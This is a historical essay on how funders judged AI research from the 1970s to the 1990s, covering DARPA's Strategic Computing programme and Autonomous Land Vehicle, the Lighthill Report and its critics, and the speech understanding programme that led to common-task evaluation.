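The evidence on whether funding fell is mixed. Funding for the three main university centres hardly fell in the early 1970s, but Roland and Shiman cite testimony from a later DARPA director, Robert Fossum, that the agency's funding fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and had still not recovered by 1979. The testimony isn't specific to AI, so this looks more like a general cut than a judgement on the field. The computing office's shift from basic to applied research is harder to attribute to a general cut. Some of the shift may have been relabelling, given how Roberts described his submissions to Congress, but SRI did lose its robot funding.

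It would therefore be misleading to call the 1970s a winter, or to call them harmless.

### Strategic Computing

Kahn took over the computing office in 1979, on condition that its budget would grow. He wanted to fund general advances in chips, computer design and AI, and let the applications follow. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, thought Congress would not pay for a "technology base" unless it could see which new weapons it would produce, and when. Kahn thought it rather futile to promise particular machines by particular dates, but he gave way.

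In 1983 this led to the Strategic Computing programme, on which DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. About 60 percent of the money was for industry. DARPA centred its pitch on three military applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army.

The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research in these years, in millions of dollars:

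| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research, with Strategic Computing | 61.5 | 94 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Applied share, with Strategic Computing | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Applied share, without it | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |

Applied research tripled, while basic research almost doubled. A scientist who complained in 1988 that the government had turned towards applications was right that applied research's share had grown, but was wrong if he meant that basic research was shrinking. The shift went beyond Strategic Computing, since the applied share doubled even excluding that programme.

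These categories are rough. DARPA budgeted all of Strategic Computing as applied, but the programme also funded a good deal of university research. When it began, DARPA's annual budget for research on image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. This was more money than vision researchers had ever had, and they received it because of a promise about a vehicle.

The Navy's system did best of the showpieces. According to the Good Science Project, its developers installed it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where it ran on the same data as the real command centre and officers told them what was wrong with it. By 1987 it had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The Air Force was eager for the pilot's assistant, which did well in early simulations but never reached a cockpit, because parts of the technology did not work well enough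 in realistic conditions. Demanding early military use could evidently produce something useful when the technology was nearly ready and users worked closely with the developers, but the Army's vehicle met neither condition.

### What demonstrations did to the Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle to drive itself more than thirty miles across a battlefield, at up to almost forty miles an hour, and report what it found. The Army saw no pressing need for a robot vehicle and didn't help pay for its early development. Clinton Kelly, who ran the showpiece projects, asked experienced vision researchers what targets would be reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and, as he later put it, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

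Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. The University of Maryland supplied the vision software. DARPA then moved the first public demonstration six months earlier, to May 1985, so Martin Marietta built the vehicle largely from off-the-shelf parts.

A video camera on the roof filmed the road. One program found the road's edges in each image and calculated the centre line. A second program compared the result with the previous few images. If the new image looked unreliable, or the vehicle had got ahead of its slow image processing, the second program steered by a stored model of the road instead. In the first demonstration, the vehicle covered about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a walking pace, and steered from camera images for roughly 85 percent of the way.

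Six months later the vehicle had to drive at 10 kilometres an hour, take a sharp curve and turn around at a junction, all without falling back on the stored model. The team added a laser range finder and a digital map of the test track, and the vehicle passed again.

Despite these successes, the vision software was fragile. A change in the light or a shadow across the road could make the vehicle behave quite differently from one day to the next. Fixing this properly would have taken time that the team was spending on the next demonstration. Preparations could begin six months ahead, and before one event the team ran 400 tests in two months. For another, it used an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park. By then, a successful demonstration was weak evidence of progress in machine vision.

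By 1985, Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, expected that a contractor with milestones to meet would have little reason to try the newest research, so he arranged for a university to build a smaller test vehicle. Carnegie Mellon won the work and built the NavLab, with $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. The NavLab had room on board for computers and graduate students, and the team did not have to give a yearly demonstration. They could therefore work on accurate but very slow methods and count on faster computers to arrive later. Haigh describes the NavLab work as an important foundation for what came afterwards.

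The two vehicles are useful to compare because they shared a sponsor, a period and many techniques, but DARPA judged them differently. The comparison is imperfect, because Carnegie Mellon had more experience than Martin Marietta of putting vision software into robots, and might have done better however DARPA judged them. The two teams also helped each other. From mid-1986 Carnegie Mellon was installing its own software on the Army's vehicle, which in the summer of 1987 drove across open country, choosing its own route around gullies, bushes and rocks.

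After another demonstration that November, DARPA officials and researchers met to decide what to do next. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company was "shopping" for existing techniques to assemble for a show when it should have been integrating new research. Kanade was hardly neutral, since his university had a rival vehicle, but what happened in the car park supports his criticism.

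DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, but few wanted it. Most preferred to collect images from its sensors and take them back to their laboratories. The test bed alone would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the Army still had no use for it. One officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

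The work kept passing DARPA's tests, but the researchers were dissatisfied. The demonstrations redirected the vision work at Martin Marietta for about three years, but they don't explain the cancellation, because DARPA had already abandoned them. By the time of the cancellation, the vehicle was expensive, and neither the soldiers nor the scientists were asking for it.

### The cuts of the late 1980s

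At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed within five years, the autonomous vehicles failed to roll, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". Haigh rejects the idea of an AI winter in the 1970s, but thinks the one McDermott described arrived much as he had predicted and lasted two decades.

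DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Civilian agencies raised theirs by about the same amount, so the federal total held steady. DARPA's leaders then quietly let Strategic Computing lapse and moved the agency's computing research towards high-performance computing, meaning fast numerical work on problems such as modelling the weather.

A near-term military test is only part of the explanation. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets anyway, and several of the programme's technologies had fallen short of their targets. The commercial market for expert systems was also collapsing, because companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. Digital Equipment Corporation, whose expert systems were the most famous in industry, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989. Even if DARPA had judged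 AI purely as science, it would still have had reasons to be disappointed. It kept funding speech recognition, which had progressed well and had an agreed way of measuring its progress.

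## British AI judged by its value to other fields

British AI researchers relied heavily on the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of research in British universities, and didn't have to satisfy the Pentagon. In September 1971 the SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for "a considered appreciation" of AI, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, a catalogue of Lighthill's papers. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluid flow, who had never worked on AI. After about two months of reading and talking to researchers, he concluded that a large part of the field had little justification.

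### Why the council wanted a review

In 1966 the University of Edinburgh set up a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception with a large SRC grant. Its founder, Donald Michie, wanted to work out how to design intelligent robots. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined him from Cambridge, but they mainly wanted to use computers to study the mind. The three soon fell out over what AI was for, and Gregory left in 1970. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group, thinks the SRC commissioned Lighthill's review because it had heard about these quarrels (*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, 2007).

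Edinburgh also wanted funding for a PDP-10, an American computer that most AI laboratories in the United States used. Michie wanted it mainly for the software, because researchers at the big American laboratories kept writing new AI languages and programs for the PDP-10, and nobody had written anything comparable for British computers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that Sussex, the other main British centre, was also asking for American hardware, and that the SRC was worried about the cost and about whether British AI was delivering what it had promised.

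Lighthill's explanation was blander. He said the SRC was receiving more and more applications from several disciplines and needed a general view. These explanations are compatible. A council considering an expensive computer for a department whose founders could not get along had good reason to want an outside opinion.

### Lighthill's argument

The SRC published the survey in early 1973 with comments from four other scientists, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

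- **Advanced automation (A)** aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, assembling products or working out chemical structures.
- **Computer-based study of the central nervous system (C)** uses programs as theories of how brains and minds work, and checks them against data from biology and psychology.
- **Building robots (B)**, which he also called the bridge, produces devices that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. He included programs that play chess or discuss toy blocks, as well as machines with cameras and arms.

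His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Automation and the study of the nervous system each have a clear aim. Each also has more in common with its neighbours, such as control engineering or neurobiology, than with the other.
2. The bridge has no clear aim of its own, and what mainly justifies it is what it contributes to the other two.
3. After 25 years it has contributed little, and its progress has been even more disappointing than theirs.
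4. Programs work well only when people build in detailed knowledge of a particular problem, so research on general methods is unlikely to do much better in future.

Lighthill concluded that AI was not a single coherent field. He expected that over the next 25 years automation and brain research would each move closer to neighbouring fields, and that funding for work linking the two would shrink. He presented this as a forecast and made no costed recommendations, but he was writing for funders who could bring it about.

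Lighthill supported the fourth premise mostly by pointing to the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possible plans as plans get longer. With ten options at each step, there are a million six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Programs therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to try, and Lighthill pointed out that people had supplied these rules. The best chess programs played like a good county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the human skill that had gone into scoring positions.

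Lighthill judged automation against conventional engineering, which was a hard test. A British firm had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had required convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He also cited ALPAC's verdict on machine translation and said that nothing since had undermined it.

The most awkward case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that could hold a conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill greatly admired it, but he thought its main value was to the psychology of language and that the combinatorial explosion would prevent it from working on wider subjects. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex and one of the four commentators, complained that Lighthill's categories were so vague that he might be crediting the bridge's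 achievements to brain research. The complaint is fair, because under such a scheme the bridge could hardly ever get credit for a success.

Lighthill approved of the study of the nervous system, which he described as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake". He judged only the bridge by its value to other fields, so his case depended heavily on the second premise, that the bridge had no aim of its own.

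### Whether intelligence is a subject of its own

John McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford and had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, rejected that premise. According to his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the field's main scientific activity was, or should have been, studying the structure of information and of problem solving "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans". Lighthill's scheme did not include this kind of research.

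McCarthy's reason was that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, experiments can uncover facts about chess that belong neither to engineering nor to biology. For example, the first chess programmers assumed, as Lighthill did, that the skill lay in scoring positions. They learned from experience that the choice of which lines of play to examine matters even more.

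McCarthy slightly overstated Lighthill's position by taking him to mean that the bridge was worthwhile only for what it gave the other categories. Lighthill had written "primarily". But Lighthill's argument requires the stronger claim, because if the bridge has some other value, it could fail to help engineers or biologists and still deserve money.

Michie rejected the same premise by comparing robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics rather than "building wind tunnels", because wind tunnels are equipment for testing aerodynamic theory. Michie thought robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence, though he admitted the theory was still "at a primitive stage". Sutherland made much the same point by proposing that B should stand for "basic".

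Lighthill's critics also disputed the premise that the bridge had contributed little. Michie and Sutherland listed programming languages and techniques that AI researchers had developed and others had adopted. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who basically agreed with Lighthill, replied that many of these ideas had come from elsewhere. Backtracking, in which a program undoes a failed step and tries another, was already an old technique. McCarthy was closer to Needham on this point than to his own allies. He thought AI had helped psychology but had contributed little to neurophysiology, and he called its contribution to practical applications "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. He therefore defended AI almost entirely as a subject in its own right.

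On the fourth premise, McCarthy agreed that programs needed a lot of knowledge about their subject. But nobody knew a good general way to represent such knowledge in a computer, and he thought finding one was a central problem of AI. Needham himself cited a counterexample to his side's argument, a theorem that Peter Hart and two colleagues at SRI had proved about the search method A*. The method uses an estimate of the distance still to go. If the estimate is never too high, A* will find a shortest route, whether the route is a road journey or a series of moves in a puzzle. But Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

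Lighthill reported a widely held view that highly general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate beyond that. The forecast held up, since such systems arrived only in the twenty-first century. A council deciding on grants for the 1970s could reasonably have cared about that timing, though a scientist who wanted to understand intelligence had less reason to.

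McCarthy wrote that he didn't see how to set a date by which AI had to solve master-level chess to avoid being a disappointment. In a televised debate at the Royal Institution in 1973, he pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Turbulence was part of Lighthill's own field, but by McCarthy's later account, preserved in SAILDART (1990), an archive of Stanford computer files, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy also recalled that the BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

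### What McCarthy conceded

McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he had several criticisms of the field himself. He thought too many researchers had "look ma, no hands" disease. They got a computer to do something for the first time and published the fact, without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. He also objected that the field's newsletter printed the scores of computer chess tournaments as though the players were people, when researchers needed to know why a program had missed the right move.

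He also thought that mathematicians in AI were too inclined to work only on theories they could already express mathematically, and that inventors of supposedly universal problem-solving schemes had made predictions that failed. Nobody had written a comprehensive review of the field, probably because the field was confused about what its main approaches and achievements were. He called AI "only moderately successful", progressing perhaps faster than most social sciences and slower than many physical sciences.

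These concessions are substantial enough that a sponsor who accepted McCarthy's view of what AI was for could still have found much to cut, especially among the programs that nobody had explained.

### Who was entitled to judge

Michie would have left much more of the judging to researchers. He wanted them to choose their own problems and sponsors to judge their work by whether it advanced computer programming. Lighthill thought that scientists with military sponsors tended to hide their disagreements, hoping to get more money for everyone, and that a poorer country like Britain could not afford this. He wanted the Science Research Council (SRC) to hear competing views before it decided.

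Michie also attacked how Lighthill had carried out the survey. Lighthill named about fifty people whose work or comments had influenced him, but Michie said the leading Americans were on the list only because Lighthill had read their papers. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot. The published version left out all of Lighthill's specific comments on British research, so readers could not tell how much of his criticism of robotics was about Edinburgh.

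The historian Jon Agar later went through both men's papers and found that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on the direction of a report that it presented as independent (*What is science for?*, 2020). Bushell, summarising this work, calls the steer "quite strong". Lighthill spent 39 full days on the report and charged £491.40.

Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. In the early 1950s, Lighthill delayed an important paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. In the early 1960s, he told applied mathematicians to stay in close contact with the people who used their work. That principle explains his views on automation well, but it explains his approval of brain research less well, because there he mainly wanted theorists to stay close to experimental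 data.

Given these beliefs, Lighthill would probably have reached a similar verdict even if nobody had steered him. But the SRC chose him, and a sponsor can influence a review just by choosing a reviewer whose standards it already knows.

Agar also found that Lighthill's map of AI closely resembled one that Michie had drawn for an official survey in 1964. Michie drew a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories from this map, directly or indirectly. Michie was objecting to a scheme much like his own, although Michie's bridge represented a channel of communication rather than a category of inferior research.

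The scientists were divided, so the dispute was not simply between them and a sponsor. Needham called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. Longuet-Higgins, who worked at the same university as Michie, agreed with Lighthill that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for this work. Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side, though Longuet-Higgins also had some sympathy for Sutherland's "basic" AI because he thought the same general problems came up in many areas of cognitive science.

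### What British AI lost

Edinburgh's record from this difficult period is more mixed than the usual story that British AI collapsed. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research "dried up quickly", and Howe describes a loss of confidence that lasted a decade.

Michie lost the most. In 1974, after an internal review, the university merged its AI groups into a single department and gave Michie a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, where he did important work on computer vision. Lighthill wrote in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was not impartial, but the reorganisation supports his claim about Michie. The report was not the only cause of these changes, because the founders had been quarrelling for years and the university had already tried one reorganisation.

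The new department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024), which calls the years after the report "a lean time". The number may be low partly because two leading researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to the university's computer science department that year. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give the SRC's spending on AI before and after 1973, so it is hard to say how much money the field lost.

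A good deal of research continued, including some of the kind Lighthill had criticised. Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and put them together. National Museums Scotland, which owns the robot, says it was developed between 1973 and 1976. Members of the team then created RAPT, a language for telling a robot what to do with objects instead of specifying each movement. Other researchers worked on automated reasoning and on teaching children through programming. Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, finished a doctorate on computer vision under Longuet-Higgins in 1977.

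David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh also wrote an influential version of Prolog, a programming language in which people state facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. They published it in 1977 for the DEC System 10, another name for the PDP-10, so Edinburgh's researchers had evidently got the use of the American computer after all.

A panel of computer specialists reporting to the SRC's own Computing Science Committee had given different advice, recommending special encouragement for machine intelligence. If the SRC had followed the panel, Michie's kind of research would probably have done better, so the SRC's decision seems to have redirected research. But the difference might have been small at first. Even Sutherland, who wanted generous support for the bridge, thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and that spending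 something like £1 million on it immediately would be unwise. American researchers wrote to Flowers to defend the field while a separate American review was raising similar doubts about AI in the United States.

### How the money came back

In 1982 Needham and another Cambridge scientist, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed British AI for the SRC's successor. Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill ten years earlier, but the two now recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, as Agar records. By then, companies were finding uses for expert systems, and Japan had started its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build advanced computers. Britain responded to Japan's project in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which funded joint projects between companies and universities.

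Edinburgh's Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project, so research that continued through the years of low funding helped to restore that funding. The department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15, and it expanded its work on robotics, expert systems, mathematical reasoning and language. The government was applying a test closer to Lighthill's than to McCarthy's, because it was paying for AI as a technology that British industry could use. Researchers could still use some of the money for fundamental problems, such as how to guide a computer through a mathematical proof.

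Alvey also paid for a five-year project at Edinburgh to recognise continuous speech in real time. Lighthill had written in 1972 that the large sums spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech were "wholly wasted".

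## Speech recognition and the agreement on a test

When Lighthill wrote that, DARPA was about a year into a five-year programme to make computers understand connected speech. Lawrence Roberts, the head of its computing office, had started the programme, Speech Understanding Research, in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. By Roberts's account, which the National Research Council repeats, Pierce said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

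Roberts wanted a system that knew 10,000 words and could understand anyone. William Woods, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), later recalled that DARPA had asked a group of experts for such a system within three years, and wanted it to work in real time with background noise. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the experts talked for a couple of days and answered, "No, we can't do that at all". But they thought an easier version was worth the risk if they had five years.

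### Numerical targets without an agreed test

The experts, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, proposed targets for 1976. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list them in full. The main ones were:

- The system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
- It should make less than 10 percent semantic error.
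- The sentences could follow "a highly artificial syntax" and concern a highly constrained task.
- The system should run in a few times real time on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second. This came to about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

A system made a semantic error when it acted on the wrong request. If it recognized "the" as "a" but still looked up the right document, that did not count as a semantic error.

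Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for another five. Few AI projects of the time had such exact goals, but nobody had specified how many speakers counted as "many", which sentences they would speak, how artificial the syntax could be or who would run the test. The National Research Council confirms that the programme began before the full details of testing were settled.

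The teams also chose different tasks. Carnegie Mellon's systems searched a collection of AI abstracts, BBN's answered questions about travel planning, and SRI's answered questions about naval ships. Their scores would be hard to compare even if every team reported its errors honestly.

### How Harpy recognised a sentence

Sound alone often doesn't determine what someone has said. Early in the programme, BBN asked people to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They got about 25 percent wrong, even though they could name several possibilities. When they could also use a computerised dictionary and their own knowledge of English, they identified 96 percent of the words. A speech system would therefore need a way to rule out words that sounded right but made no sense.

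Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon, did this by working out every permitted sentence in advance. Erman and colleagues explain the method with a grammar that permits only six sentences. "Please help" can be followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something".

A program first turned the grammar into a network of words, in which each route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted these where two words ran together. For Carnegie Mellon's real task, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, the network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to prepare.

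Harpy divided speech into short segments and compared them with stored examples of speech sounds. It moved through the network one segment at a time, keeping a running score for each route. After each segment, it dropped every route whose score had fallen too far behind the best. If "help" and "show" matched about equally well, Harpy kept both until later sounds separated them. With this method, called beam search, Harpy typically had to check only about 3 percent of the network.

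In the final tests Harpy got every word right in 91 percent of sentences and understood 95 percent correctly (Petrick, 1977, *Report on 1977 ACL Panel on Speech Understanding and Computational Linguistics*). It used less than a tenth of the computing the targets allowed. The table gives the official results as Erman and colleagues reprint them. "Choices" means the average number of words the grammar allowed to come next. Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other system, has two figures because the team tested it with two grammars. The last row is from System Development Corporation (SDC), which was working with SRI.

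| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Choices | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "Many" | Not set | Not set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| BBN | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

### Why a restricted grammar makes the score easier

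Harpy had the lowest error rate but also one of the easiest grammars. The tiny grammar above shows how much this can matter. Suppose each wrong word the grammar allows has an independent 1 percent chance of matching the sound better than the right word does.

Suppose someone says "please show us everything". The grammar requires "please" as the first word and allows two words at each of the other three places. The recognizer therefore has only three wrong words to reject. If it has a 99 percent chance of rejecting each one, its chance of getting the whole sentence right is 0.99³, or about 97 percent. Without the grammar, any of the seven words in the vocabulary could come at any of the four places, so there are 24 wrong words to reject and the chance falls to 0.99²⁴, or about 79 percent. The vocabulary and the quality of the sound matching are the same in both cases.

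The same arithmetic roughly describes the real systems. If a sentence has six words and each rival has a 0.05 percent chance of winning, a system with 33 choices at each place would get 91 percent of sentences right, as Harpy did. With BBN's 196 choices, the same system would get only 56 percent right.

BBN's system got 41 percent right, and the grammar was only part of the problem. When BBN switched to a smaller vocabulary and cut the choices from 196 to 67, its score rose only to 48 percent. Petrick records other reasons the panellists gave for Carnegie Mellon's lead. For example, its researchers could run ten sentences an hour and BBN only ten a night, so Carnegie Mellon had far more chances to find and fix mistakes.

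A small experiment on Hearsay-II separated the effect of grammar from that of vocabulary. With 250 words and the tightest grammar, the system misunderstood two of 34 sentences. It misunderstood four with 1,000 words and the same grammar, and seven with 250 words and a looser grammar. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that the programme's headline target of 1,000 words was a poor measure of difficulty. The number of words the grammar allowed at each point may have mattered more, and the targets set no minimum for it.

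Carnegie Mellon had followed the rules, because the targets explicitly allowed a highly artificial syntax. BBN had chosen a harder problem than the targets required and got no credit for it.

### Whether the programme had succeeded

In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called the programme one of the few in AI whose five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". Judged by the programme's written numerical targets, that is reasonable. But some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers, including George Heilmeier, by then its director, thought the programme had failed.

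They had some good arguments. Only one system had clearly met the targets, and SRI and SDC never tested the system they were supposed to be building together. Harpy was tested on five speakers, which is not obviously "many", and it had first been trained on about 20 sentences from each of them. Reddy's own figures show that unfamiliar voices were harder. On strings of spoken digits, Harpy got 2 percent of words wrong, but 7 percent when it used general sound patterns for 20 speakers, half of them new.

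The test speakers also read out sentences that the grammar permitted. A naval officer making a request in his own words could easily have said a sentence that was not in the network. The computing target assumed a much faster computer than the researchers had. On a machine that ran a million instructions per second, Harpy would have needed almost a minute and a half for a three-second sentence.

Licklider, who had helped to set the targets, thought the programme had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". In his view, it lacked a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". DARPA's managers seem to have wanted something that would impress a visitor, though the written targets did not require it.

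But the dispute over the test can't be the whole explanation, because DARPA was short of money before it had any final results to judge. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's final demonstration, the DARPA officer in charge of the programme told the other agencies at the workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He doubted that DARPA could keep paying at the same level.

DARPA ended the programme in 1976 without funding the second five years. This probably counts as redirection, since Roberts had planned to continue and one system had met the researchers' own targets. But a tight budget might have shrunk the second phase even if everyone had agreed that the first had worked.

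When asked, the 1977 panellists knew of no one who still had a government contract for speech recognition. Researchers who had lost DARPA funding were competing for a fixed pool of money at the National Science Foundation. Donald Walker of SRI complained that DARPA had brought groups together, educated them and then disbanded them. He also thought the pressure to produce a working system had kept researchers from following many promising paths. Woods thought more intermediate results might have kept the sponsors interested.

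Some of the work survived in industry. James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had built Dragon, a system on which Harpy was partly based. Dragon used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a hidden sequence of states and calculate which sequence most likely produced the sound. Baker and his wife Janet joined IBM, which was already working on speech recognition that relied much less on restrictive grammars. They later founded Dragon Systems to sell speech recognition.

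### Common-task evaluation

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, made evaluation central to the new work. The National Research Council says that managers and researchers agreed on the methods and criteria beforehand this time because of the controversy over the earlier tests.

The arrangement became known as the common task framework. In *common-task evaluation*, all the funded teams attempt the same task, and a referee scores them in the same way:

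1. The sponsor and the teams agree on a task, such as writing down the words in a set of recordings.
2. The referee collects recordings with correct transcripts and gives every team the same portion to develop its system on. For DARPA, the referee was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
3. The referee keeps the rest as a hidden test set. When the test comes, the teams run their systems on recordings they have never heard and send back the output.
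4. The referee scores the output by a metric that everyone knew in advance.
5. The teams compare scores and methods, and the process starts again with new test material, usually a year later.

The usual metric in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "please show us everything" and the system writes "please show me everything now", the transcript has one wrong word and one extra word. Two errors for four spoken words is an error rate of 50 percent.

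Such a test would have prevented much of the 1976 quarrel. BBN and Carnegie Mellon would have tested their systems on the same sentences from the same speakers, and neither could have gained by choosing an easier subject. A team could still have objected to the task, but it would have had to do so before seeing the scores.

The test also made relabelling harder, because no choice of phrase lowers a word error rate.

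### What the sponsor and the researchers gained

In *Emerging trends* (2017), the language researcher Kenneth Church credits Wayne with ending a funding winter in speech and language caused by Pierce's criticisms. Pierce had accused the field of glamour and deceit. Church calls Wayne's emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and it meant that a sponsor who distrusted researchers' promises no longer had to rely on them.

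Church also wrote that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time, and *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) repeated the claim. It is too strong for AI in general, since DARPA was also paying for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which it judged by demonstrations. It is more plausible for speech, where DARPA had already paid for one programme and fallen out with researchers over the result. Evaluation may also have helped speech research survive the cuts of the late 1980s by letting DARPA's managers see that error rates were falling.

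According to the National Research Council, every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached products. Groups without DARPA funding also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, so DARPA's success criterion was influencing research well beyond the work it paid for.

Researchers could also learn faster. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a change from getting results about twice a year to being able to evaluate experiments every hour. Once a team had the data and the metric, it could try a small change and immediately see whether the score improved. Small improvements added up, though breakthroughs were still rare.

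By 1997 Dragon Systems was selling a program for personal computers that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for. Dragon had held a series of DARPA contracts since 1986. Faster computers helped make the product possible, as did the statistical approach that Baker had begun under the earlier programme. The bad test at the end of that programme does not show that the 1970s money was wasted.

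### What the test may have crowded out

The National Research Council also warns that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches. Suppose, for example, that the established method has an error rate of 10 percent, which falls by half a point a year, while a new method starts at 15 percent and improves by four points a year. The new method has the higher error rate in the first year and in the second (11 percent against 9.5), but the lower one in the third (7 percent against 9). A sponsor who drops the worst performer every year would drop the new method before it overtook the established one.

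Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about such changes. Older academics remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables or statements of work. Researchers gave small demonstrations, and a demonstration was impressive if it did something no machine had done before. One interviewee said that Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, instead had the attitude of "show me the metrics" every year.

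Some interviewees missed the older culture's willingness to take risks. They thought the demand for immediate results had, until about 2011, discouraged work on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Others strongly disagreed and said that shared tests had brought people together and helped the field abandon methods that were elegant but worked badly.

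These accounts are memories, and people who did well under the old system have reason to remember it fondly. Speech research funders were not very patient even in 1971, when the programme had a deadline and a numerical error target. McCarthy complained in the 1970s about researchers who got a computer to do something for the first time and explained nothing, so some of what the metrics replaced was probably no great loss.

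Koch and Peterson (2024) make a broader version of the complaint in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Using interviews and computational analysis, they argue that benchmarking, the practice of comparing methods on a standard dataset and metric, created the conditions for AI's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models (neural networks with many layers). They think this concentration has brought great achievements but has also held back progress on making AI explainable and reducing its environmental harm.

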